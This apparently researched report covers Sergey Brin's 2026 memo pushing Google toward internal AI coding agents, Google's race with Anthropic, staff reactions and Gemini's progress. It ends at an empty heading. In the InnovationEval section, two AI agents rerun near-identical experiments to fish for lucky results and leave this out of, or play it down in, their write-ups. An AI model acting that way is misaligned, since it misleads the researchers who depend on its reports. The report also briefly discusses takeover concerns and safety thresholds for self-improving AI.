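The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused this. The likely cause was reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI also found that the best scores across the industry began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these models appeared.

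Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist asks why the 2025 jump should not be the same improvement arriving later.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, and claims that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. But OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after its jump, without much help from agents, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not enough to show that AI is the main cause. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. They may be good, given how much its staff saw, but the public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence that AI was the main cause.

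Brin's argument depends more on why Anthropic gained than on how fast it did. If Anthropic gained mainly from a better training method, Google could catch up by finding or copying that method. If it gained from its agents, using weaker agents would slow Google's research, and improving them would be as urgent as Brin thought.

### What AI can do without researchers

METR studied researchers working with AI. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself, and the results were poor.

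In the test, called InnovationEval, the agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, Epoch chose SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to one AI chip running for about four months. They had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer.

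Neither model invented anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. Sol's technique also made training much slower, so Epoch lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments so that some would do well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A company relying on such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

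Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the right idea even when they had it.

InnovationEval has tested only one discovery so far, and its bar is high because Epoch picked a human project that had succeeded. Many human projects with the same budget would also fail to produce anything as good as SDPO. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check, unlike much real research.

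These findings don't contradict METR's. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". An agent that would fail alone can still help a researcher a lot, because the researcher can throw out its bad results. The evidence from late 2026 fits the early stage Brin described in 2025, in which AI improves itself with a lot of human help. It does not show that AI has reached the stage in Cai's definition, where people are no longer needed.

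### Whether the race has an end

AGI is a vague finish line for Brin's "final sprint". Li notes in *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* that the industry has no universally accepted definition of it. A company could reach AGI by its own definition while its rivals were still competing. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a way to classify levels of AGI. By early 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that his company knew how to build AGI and was aiming for "superintelligence" next.

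Brin could reply that the sprint ends at takeoff, when a company's AI can improve itself with little help and the company might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. That reply assumes self-improvement would keep accelerating, but it might run into limits such as scarce chips and harder problems. Ho and Whitfill argue in an essay for Epoch AI that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

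METR's assessment has made a fast takeoff look more likely to many people who follow the subject. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and one year of faster progress can't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Cotra writes that simply extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

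### Whether a lead would last

Better agents could increase a leader's advantage without making it permanent. Suppose Anthropic's agents are six months ahead of Google's and have just become good enough to double the pace of research. By the time Google reaches the same point six months later, Anthropic has made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap between their models has doubled. But Google's research then speeds up as well, so it can cover that year's progress in six months and is still six months behind.

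In this simple case, a lag in coding makes Google's models look worse and worse for a while, but the delay doesn't grow. Google could shorten it by hiring people from Anthropic or copying published methods. The delay would grow only if Anthropic used its six-month lead to gain something Google could not get later, such as the customers and coding data that Gajwani worried about.

Recent leads have been short. OpenAI led for a while after its jump in 2024, and Anthropic later caught up. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 but lost it within months, and its Gemini 4 models brought it back near the front by the end of 2026. These changes are a reason to doubt that one bad spring would decide the contest, but they are only weak evidence about the future because most happened before AI was doing much of the research.

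It is also becoming harder to know who is ahead. Anthropic's acceleration is clear when its unreleased models are included, but Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at its public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Brin would have known how good Google's unreleased models were, but could only have guessed at Anthropic's.

Losing to Anthropic would also hurt Google less than losing to most rivals, because Google owns part of Anthropic. But the stake is non-voting, so it would give Google no say in how Anthropic used its lead.

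### Racing and caution

A company that thinks a race is nearly over has a reason to cut corners. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives all the competing companies a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Taking people out is especially dangerous with agents like those in Epoch's test, which produced misleading results that people caught by checking them.

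Brin's 2025 memo partly supports this worry. In its last point, he complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts" and said the company had to stop building "nanny products". The Verge took this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. He may have meant only that Gemini refused too many harmless requests, which was a fair complaint about many chatbots. Either way, he put it in a list of things Google should do to win a race. The public part of the 2026 memo doesn't mention safety.

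The usual defence of racing is that a company that slows down alone lets a less careful one win. That argument was harder to make against Anthropic by the autumn. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, according to Brinsa. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Brin wrote his memo months before any of this, but if he wrote it after the April preview, he knew that Anthropic was holding Claude Mythos back from the public.

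Google's record in 2026 is mixed. On September 30 it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (AFP (2026), *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). A company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't have done this. A month earlier, the Russian technology site iXBT had reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that deals with public policy and governments (Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). The move could make them more independent of the people under pressure to release models, or it could reduce their influence over those people. No evidence connects the move to Brin's memo.

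Google DeepMind also has a written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers the very thing Brin was aiming for. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The September 2025 version had two for AI research:

- **Acceleration:** Google has used the model to develop AI, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
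- **Automation:** the model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

An earlier version of the policy, from the same month as Brin's 2025 memo, gave doubling the pace as an example of substantial acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about that high, though it uses a different starting period. If Brin's plan worked equally well at Google, Gemini would be at or near a level that Google had classed as dangerous. The policy requires safeguards at that level but does not forbid reaching it, so this doesn't make the plan a breach.

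Google changed the framework again in September 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google raised security to "level 2+" for three types of dangerous capability and added "tracked" levels below its thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tracked levels should give Google more warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, already uses them to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

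Restricting a model's public release does little to reduce the risk from self-improvement, because the model can still speed up AI research inside the company. Google recognized this in 2025, when it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Those reviews are especially important for the strike team's work because Google never planned to release the models it trained on its private code.

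## How staff and observers reacted

No Google employee seems to have responded to Brin's memo on the record. Much of what looks like a reaction to it was about something else, such as a critic's post from a week earlier or the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer.

| When (2026) | Who spoke | What they were responding to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 13 | Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer | A conversation with a friend at Google |
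| April 13–14 | Demis Hassabis and other Google staff | Yegge's post |
| April 20 | A Google spokesperson | The article that revealed the memo |
| April 20 | Yegge again | The replies to his post |
| April 21 | Current and former staff and executives, in Bloomberg | Google's position in AI coding |
| May | Anonymous staff, on an internal message board | Google's AI tools and its annual conference |
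| August | Four current and former DeepMind employees, in Fortune | Delays to Gemini and Hassabis's change of role |

Legal limits may have kept some staff quiet. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding restrictions on what they could say.

Staff have criticised Google openly over other matters. In April the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and more than 580 employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". No similar protest against the memo has become public. An order about which tool to use probably seemed minor next to military work, and it covered far fewer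 people.

### Who could use Claude at Google

Google banned most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, according to the Bloomberg article in The Star. Employees could ask for an exception if they had a business reason, one former employee said. Three former employees said some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including those working on Gemini, internal applications and open-source models.

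Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* gave a similar account that month. Three people told the outlet that some DeepMind employees had received access to Claude for coding "in recent months". Bloomberg and Business Insider may have spoken to some of the same people, so there could be fewer than six sources in total.

Bloomberg didn't explain the security concerns. One might be that Google's search code would leave the company, because a coding agent's harness puts the contents of files into the prompt. If an engineer at the online shop asks Claude Code to add gift cards, the shop's payment code goes to whoever runs the model. Another concern might be that the agent can run commands on the engineer's computer, where a mistake or an attack could do damage.

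Another risk of depending on a rival's tool is that the rival can withdraw it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, as Bloomberg noted, citing Wired. Anthropic had more reason to stay on good terms with Google, which invested in it and supplied it with chips.

Security is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The code behind Gemini must be among Google's most valuable secrets, yet the Gemini team was one of the teams using Claude Code. Google may have given that team a more secure version or decided that better tools were worth the risk. It also had a commercial reason to keep everyone else on its own products, since it needed users to find the faults in them.

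One of the former employees defended the exceptions, telling Bloomberg, "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google." The argument is reasonable for a laboratory in a hurry, but it implies to engineers outside DeepMind that they are not among the best people.

Business Insider called the two groups the "haves and have-nots" and reported that the divide was causing tension as Google pressed more employees to adopt AI. A Google Maps engineer might have faced the same expectations as a DeepMind colleague, with a manager asking for more AI use and possibly a performance review that counted it, while using an agent that both of them thought was weaker.

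Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, says that one proposal for treating everyone equally was to take Claude away from the whole company. DeepMind objected so strongly that several engineers "reportedly" threatened to leave. The story probably comes from anonymous accounts that Yegge posted, which would make it third-hand in the newsletter. The threat is plausible because rival laboratories were eager to hire these engineers, but none of them has confirmed making it.

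Brin's order was awkward for the Gemini engineers who had been favoured with access to Claude. He wanted to force them to use Google's agents for long tasks, where Claude would have helped them most. A strict version of the order would have left them with Claude only for small jobs.

In September, Google gave more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5, according to *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026), which cites a Business Insider report based on employees familiar with the change. Engineers had to use the model through Antigravity and within quotas. A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use certain outside models alongside Gemini for specialized work.

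This arrangement makes it harder to say what counts as an "internal agent". An engineer who runs Claude in Antigravity is using Google's harness with Anthropic's model, so Google can learn about faults in Antigravity but little about Gemini. The quotas could make this worse, because engineers with limited access to Claude will tend to save it for difficult jobs and give Gemini the easy ones. Google would then see fewer of the failures on long tasks that Brin wanted to fix. But engineers who get more done with Claude may build a better Gemini sooner.

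### The quarrel over Steve Yegge's post

The public argument over Google's use of AI began a week before the one over the memo. On April 13, Yegge posted on X about a chat with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. He wrote that Google's engineers had the same "AI adoption footprint" as John Deere, the tractor company. Willison (2026) quotes the main part of the post.

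Yegge claimed that Google was average rather than unusually bad. He thought that across most of the industry, 20% of engineers used agents heavily, 20% refused to use AI and 60% still worked with chat tools or simpler coding assistants. According to his friend, the split was the same at Google. Yegge blamed an industry-wide hiring freeze of more than 18 months, which meant that nobody was arriving from outside to tell Google how "utterly mediocre" its engineering had become.

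That explanation is weaker than the claim, because Google had brought in some outsiders from the startup Windsurf in 2025 to work on coding agents. They may have been too few to influence the rest of the company.

Yegge had a following and had worked at Google for about 13 years. In 2011, his internal memo criticising the company accidentally became public, and in 2018 he published another critical essay explaining why he had left. VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back* reported that the new post had 1.9 million views within a day or so, but his evidence about Google came from one unnamed friend.

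The friend also complained that some employees could not use Claude Code because Google regarded it as "the enemy", and that Gemini was not yet good enough for the most demanding work with agents.

Hassabis told Yegge that the friend should "do some actual work" and called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait", but gave no figures. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agents for coding every week. He also listed their tools, including custom models and groups of agents that work together.

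Jaana Dogan, a software engineer at Google, wrote, "Everyone I work with uses @antigravity like every second of the day." Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at DeepMind, said that teams had agents "running 24/7". Unlike Yegge's, these accounts are first-hand, but people who work on AI at Google are probably among the company's heaviest users of AI.

Osmani's figure of 40,000 engineers using an agent each week is the best evidence on either side. If they were only 20% of Google's software engineers, Google would have 200,000, far more than it employs. So the share who used an agent each week was well above 20%.

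Yegge could still have been right about heavy users. In a group of 100 engineers who fit his pattern, 20 would rely on agents, 20 would refuse to use AI and 60 would mostly use chat. If 45 of those 60 gave an agent one small job during the week, 65 of the 100 would count as weekly users, but only 20 would have changed how they work.

In his answer to Hassabis, Yegge asked how many tokens Google's engineers used and whether agents had replaced their older ways of working. He offered to retract his criticism if Google could show that it met his standard. Dogan objected that judging engineers by tokens was like judging a great writer by the amount of text they produced. She had a good point, given that staff at Meta and Amazon wasted tokens to climb leaderboards. A better test would be the share of long jobs that agents finish and engineers accept, but Google has not published that figure.

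The two sides also disagreed about whether employees could use Claude. Osmani wrote that they could "even use @AnthropicAI's models on Vertex", the Google Cloud service that offers AI models to businesses. A week later, Bloomberg reported the ban on Claude Code. Both could be true, because Claude is a model and Claude Code is a harness. For example, Google might have let an engineer use Claude on Vertex to build a customer demo but forbidden the same engineer to use Claude Code on Google's own code. The friend was broadly right that many employees could not use Claude Code, although Bloomberg's sources gave security as the reason rather than rivalry.

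On April 20, Yegge wrote that employees from several parts of Google had contacted him separately and anonymously. He said they generally supported his original post, feared being identified, and were concerned about what they saw as bullying by his critics.

These accounts add some support, but it's hard to say how much. Unhappy employees had an obvious reason to write to Yegge, and satisfied ones could defend the company in public without risk. Outsiders can't check how many people wrote to him or what they knew. The fear they described is plausible, since the head of DeepMind had just told one of their colleagues to do some actual work.

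The memo became public on the same day as Yegge's follow-up, and it makes Hassabis's "completely false" hard to defend. The friend had said that Gemini was not good enough for the most demanding agent work, and Brin made much the same complaint when he wrote that Google had to bridge a gap in "agentic execution". Brin also thought that Gemini's engineers had to be forced to use agents for long jobs, so he can't have believed that all of them already did so "every second of the day".

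However, the memo doesn't confirm Yegge's percentages. Brin's order covered only Gemini engineers, while the friend described the whole company. Hassabis may have objected mainly to the comparison with a tractor maker.

### Speed and code quality

Former employees told Bloomberg about a "philosophical clash" inside Google between AI researchers, who wanted to move as quickly as possible, and more traditional senior engineers, who had exacting standards for code quality.

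The Next Web described a slightly different disagreement, in which some engineers resisted Brin's push because they thought people should still write important code. A senior engineer who cares about quality might accept an agent's refund code after a careful review, and better agents could win that engineer over. Someone who thinks people should write important code would reject it however good it was, perhaps because writing the code is how an engineer comes to understand it.

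The researchers and the senior engineers may each have been right about their own work. A researcher often writes a program to test one idea, runs it and throws it away, so clumsy code matters little. A hidden bug can still produce a false result, but the researcher can usually rerun the experiment. Code for payments or search may stay in use for ten years, and dozens of people who didn't write it will have to change it, so a shortcut that saves an hour today could add weeks to their work.

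Gemini's engineers run experiments and maintain the large systems that train the models, where a fault can waste a great deal of computing power. As far as outsiders have seen, Brin's order did not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

Jokes on Memegen, Google's internal message board for memes, show what some of the reviewers thought. A meme from May 2026 depicts someone who made "massive changes" by "vibe coding" (letting AI write code without looking at it closely) as a happily dancing Barbie, and the people who have to review the changes as a haunted-looking Oppenheimer. More than 160 employees gave it a thumbs up, according to 404 Media.

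Another meme contrasted the AI shown on stage at Google I/O, the company's annual conference, which "writes an operating system", with the AI employees had at work, which "invents fake proto fields". A proto describes how a program stores its data, divided into named fields. At the online shop, an agent making this mistake might write code that looks sensible but can't work, because it reads a customer's "gift card balance" from a record that has no such entry.

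One employee told 404 Media that dozens of new anti-AI memes appeared every week and guessed that the total over a year was between the high hundreds and the thousands. They became more common when Google announced products, updated a model or had trouble with Jetski. The reporter had seen dozens but could not confirm the total. Google has a huge number of employees and mocking the company is a large part of Memegen's purpose, so a few hundred votes are weak evidence of general opinion, and the memes are more useful as a list of specific faults.

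An employee quoted in the same article said pressure to speed up with AI was "bumping into" Google's systems and engineering culture, which the company had built to be stable and "intentionally slow". Another complaint was that AI could easily generate 100 tasks, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company encouraged engineers to test and criticise its internal tools, and that it was important to keep people involved in overseeing AI's work. The first point fairly describes dogfooding, and the memes suggest that engineers did criticise the tools a lot. The point about oversight is closer to the senior engineers' view than to Brin's talk of making models the "primary developers", though Brin may well have expected people to keep reviewing the code.

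### Burnout and Brin's presence

By August some staff were exhausted. "I've been pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time," a DeepMind engineer told Nolan. The engineer said people worked so hard because they felt they had to catch up, but that telling them to do it constantly "usually doesn't work that well, and people do burn out".

In a February 2025 memo, Brin called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity." The engineer's complaint directly challenges that advice, although the engineer didn't mention the memo in the published quotations. A person can work 60 hours in the last week before a deadline and recover afterwards, but Google published no end date for its "final sprint."

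The same engineer approved of Brin's involvement, calling him "incredibly hands-on", and said Hassabis never seemed to walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. A former employee said Hassabis was "known but not seen". Google disputed this, saying Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited the one in California and covered both time zones.

Hassabis himself had been pleased with Brin's return. In February he told Fortune (2026) that having the founders so involved had "been fantastic".

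One anonymous engineer supplied the remarks about 60-hour weeks, the description of Brin and the claim that Google had "dropped the ball" on coding, so the evidence on burnout comes from fewer people than it may seem. But all four current and former employees who spoke to Nolan agreed that technical difficulties and having to catch up for the second time in less than five years had hurt morale.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also reported low morale, which some people at the company partly blamed for the lateness of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Nolan's sources said instead that being behind made people unhappy. Both could be true, in which case each delay would make the next one more likely.

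An employee quoted by 404 Media felt "kind of burnt out" because of constant changes of direction rather than long hours. Google had cancelled a testing project the employee was supposed to work on and moved them to one about agents. They said AI projects took priority and everything else got pushed aside. They had "zero motivation" and were applying for other jobs. Suddenly making agents a company priority is likely to cause more of these changes. Cancelling a testing project was also an odd choice, since testing had become one of the bottlenecks as AI wrote more code.

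Google told Fortune that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Those researchers were presumably sincere, but happy employees can speak under their own names much more easily than unhappy ones. Several of DeepMind's best-known researchers had left for rivals by then. Nolan's sources said frustration was only one reason for the departures. Others included the chance to get shares in companies about to go public.

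None of these employees blamed their exhaustion on Brin's order to use agents. The order could have made the pressure worse by making them use a slow tool during a long week, or eased it if the agents took over tedious work, but there is no evidence either way.

### What outside observers thought

Most articles about the memo repeated The Information's report and added little opinion. TechRadar was a partial exception. It described Google as "rattled" by Anthropic's progress and said Gemini was already "pretty adept" at writing code. This fits public tests, in which Gemini was close to Claude Opus 4.6 in some kinds of agent work.

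Two former Google executives, discussing the company's general position, told Bloomberg that it needed to move quickly. Raj Gajwani thought the data that coding tools produce would help the winner build the next model. Deepti Srivastava, who now runs the startup Snow Leopard, said "speed is your only moat" and thought the market was moving too fast for large companies, which like to think things over before they act.

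A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. If speed is the only one, Google's money, chips and billions of users would not protect it from a faster rival, and Brin was right to be alarmed. But Srivastava and Gajwani both work at AI startups, which have few advantages over Google except speed. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with Google's past. ChatGPT caught the company badly off guard in 2022, and three years later Gemini 3 was at or near the front. A small company that fell so far behind might not have survived long enough to catch up.

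Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan in August that Google's models lagged significantly on coding agents. But he said Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, whereas winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google designs its own chips, rents out computing power and has products that billions of people use. If programmers prefer Claude, Google can still earn money by selling Anthropic the computing power that runs it.

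If revenue from coding tools was the worry, Hill-Smith's argument makes Brin's alarm look excessive, because Google could have tolerated being third for a while. But if Brin thought that coding agents would soon lead to AI that improves itself, Google's chips and customers would protect it less, because a rival with much better AI might overtake Google in those areas too. Hill-Smith was talking about business competition, and his remarks don't address that possibility.

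*The Actual Reason Why Google "Fell Out" of the AI Race*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, goes further than Hill-Smith. It argues that Google is no longer quite competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, despite what its executives say in public, but that writing the company off would be a serious mistake. Its starting point is that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to improve itself soon. The article calls its theory "informed speculation".

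Brin's memo fits this theory poorly. He told staff, rather than the public, that Google had to win "the final sprint", which suggests he thought Google was in the same race as everyone else. Brin and the company's other leaders may have wanted different things, but he had enough influence over Gemini for his view to matter.

Programmers on the technology site Slashdot also discussed the Bloomberg article. One described Gemini as "okay" and cheaper, but less polished and accurate than the best models. This programmer used an expensive model for the hard parts of a job, at up to 25 cents per prompt, then switched to cheaper ones to fill in the details. Another had used Antigravity to build a program for collecting data from websites in a few hours, which would otherwise have taken many days. Someone replied that the programmer still hadn't learned the technique involved.

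Anonymous comments like these are weak evidence, but the first one raises the possibility that programmers divide their work between models. Google could then have a decent business in cheap, routine coding without beating Claude at the hardest jobs, which people tend to overlook when they talk about a race. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low running costs would have helped Google in that business, but it would not have satisfied Brin, because routine coding is not what he meant by "complex, multistep tasks".

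Another Slashdot reader guessed that Google hoped to wait out some of the excitement about AI and then use its strength in advertising to sell decent products. Brin's memo is good evidence against that guess, since he told staff to bridge a gap "urgently".

### AI safety and the goal of self-improvement

No well-known AI safety commentator seems to have written about the memo itself, perhaps because its aim was no longer surprising. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, written about a month after OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, describes AI researchers in San Francisco who had come to see self-improving AI as a real possibility. Many staff at the leading companies believed AI would soon automate their jobs.

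Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was "a present phenomenon". OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. Google DeepMind had reported a year earlier that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. Given these statements, a report that Brin wanted AI takeoff was not very surprising, and the news for most readers was that Google thought it was losing.

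Safety advocates did respond later, when DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry set up a "self-regulatory organization" to deal with the risks of advanced AI. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* collects some of the replies. Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence rather than let the industry regulate itself. Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, thought the dangers Hassabis described called for backing off rather than voluntary standards.

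Leahy and Scher would presumably have objected to Brin's goal too, since they rejected even a proposal meant to make such AI safer. Google could offer the usual defence that a careful company should not leave the field to others. Leahy's prohibition would avoid that problem in principle because it would bind every company, but governments would have to agree on it and enforce it.

Another question in the same collection is whether Hassabis's scheme would cover a powerful model that a company never releases and uses only to develop stronger AI. This applies closely to the strike team. If the scheme would not cover such a model, Google could train a coding model on its private code, use it to help develop the next Gemini and never have to show it to the new organization.

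## Whether Google closed the gap by December 2026

In November 2026, seven months after Brin's memo became public, Google released a model that matched Anthropic's coding agents on an independent index at about half the cost. Google's position had worsened over the summer, when it gave up on a flagship model and lost several of its best-known researchers.

### The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May and promised to release it in June. It launched Antigravity 2.0 around the same time, so it had a newer harness but no new flagship model to run in it. Google missed the June release date and then another in mid-July.

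The model fell short of Google's internal goals for coding, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's interviews with ten current and former employees. Google changed Gemini's training data to try to fix this, but one of the ten said the results were disappointing. It is unclear what the new data was or at which stage of training Google used it. The strike team already existed by then, so Google fell short even while it was working to improve Gemini's coding.

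Customers had to make do with Flash, Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, and they disagreed about how good it was. A product manager at the design company Figma said it hit "a sweet spot of speed and quality". Freddy Vega, who runs the education company Platzi, found the new Flash slower and more expensive than the previous version, and his team moved to Anthropic.

By September, Google had apparently dropped 3.5 Pro. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had discarded internal versions because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon". Mehta (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* that the next Pro model might not arrive until Gemini 4.

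A flagship costs more to run than Flash, so customers need a good reason to pay for it. If the extra size brought only a small gain, Google's training methods may have been using it poorly. Flash was also improving so fast that 3.5 Pro had a better model to beat every few weeks. People cited by the Journal said Flash models take less computing power to modify, which let several research teams try different ideas at once. That was a big advantage for a company short of chips.

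### The strike team's wider job

Google had reorganised the strike team and given it a formal structure by early July. The Information, citing people familiar with the changes, reported that the team would change how Google trained its models to make them better at coding and other work, such as creating presentations.

The team's wider scope followed the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were extending their coding tools to other office work. The same skills help with both. An agent has to find the right files, make a plan, do the work and check it, whether it is adding gift cards to the online shop or turning the shop's sales figures into slides. But the change also gave the team more to do before it had caught up in coding. The new approach to training suggests that the first one was not working well enough.

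### Departures and the change of leadership

In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic, Nolan reports. One engineer told her Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay. A Google spokesperson said people in the industry regularly moved between companies.

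The biggest change came on August 5, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, whom Cai describes as Gemini's original technical co-leads, left the same day to start a company, and Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

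Google presented the leadership changes as good news in a public announcement titled *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected, and Google did not blame either on the late models. Pichai did tell staff that "we have to accelerate all this work".

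But one anonymous DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company responds with "a huge reorg". Three anonymous engineers thought power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California. The spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research.

The reshuffle changed less for Gemini than the headlines implied. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the development of the models for more than a year, so he was in charge both when Google fell behind and when it caught up. He did gain the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, a spokesperson told Cai, and one source said that leaders in the cloud division expected his appointment to ease the dispute over who got Google's AI chips.

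Many outsiders took the news as a sign of decline. Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer, wrote that it was "so over" for the company, though within three months that looked premature. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the subscription service Every, thought that Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive and that Hassabis cared more about other kinds of research.

### Brin's daily work on Gemini

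In June, Yara (2026) reported in *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦* that Brin had answered questions for nearly half an hour at a small gathering at AGI House in Silicon Valley. According to a summary of the session, he admitted that Google was late on coding and called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team. This seems to be the closest he has come to repeating the memo's complaint to outsiders.

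In September, *Business Insider* described Brin's working life in more detail, based on interviews with eight current and former employees. He was working from a former small snack area in Gradient Canopy, a building near Google's headquarters. Kavukcuoglu worked there too, and the teams responsible for Gemini's coding sat nearby, according to Fischer (2026), in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*.

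According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, the outlet attributed Brin's growing influence partly to his ability to get around the bureaucracy of a company with 200,000 employees and obtain scarce resources. Insiders had partly blamed bureaucracy and disputes over computing power for Google's lag. A founder who sits next to the coding teams can settle some of those disputes quickly. This ability probably helped Gemini more than anything he wrote in a memo, though none of the eight accounts includes a specific decision that outsiders could check.

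### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released on September 2, was the first sign of a recovery in coding. Engineers who compared models in Jetski preferred it to Anthropic's Opus, according to IT之家's summary of the Journal's report, *编程追赶OpenAI与Anthropic* (2026). Google's internal tests also showed that the model had significantly narrowed the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. Pearl (2026) notes in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* that these claims came from anonymous insiders.

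Some support came from outside Jetski. The model topped DeepSWE, a coding leaderboard, according to Slashdot's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash, Its Third Flash Model In Six Weeks* (2026). But it ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and it was Google's best model.

A model can rank tenth on the index and still be the favourite in Jetski, because the index covers much more than coding and Flash models are fast. If Google had trained the model on its private code, that would also have helped it inside the company. The engineers' preference doesn't show that they finished more work, since the developers in METR's first trial liked using AI even though it slowed them down.

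Google also said that AI agents had helped to build the model. In its September announcement, it described long-running loops of agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". It had described such a loop in May only for two agents building and playing a game, and in August for training a robotics model. If the September claim is accurate, people at Google were using internal agents on Gemini itself for the kind of long job that Brin had named. Google did not say in the announcement how much the loops improved the model or how much people had to help.

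### Gemini 4

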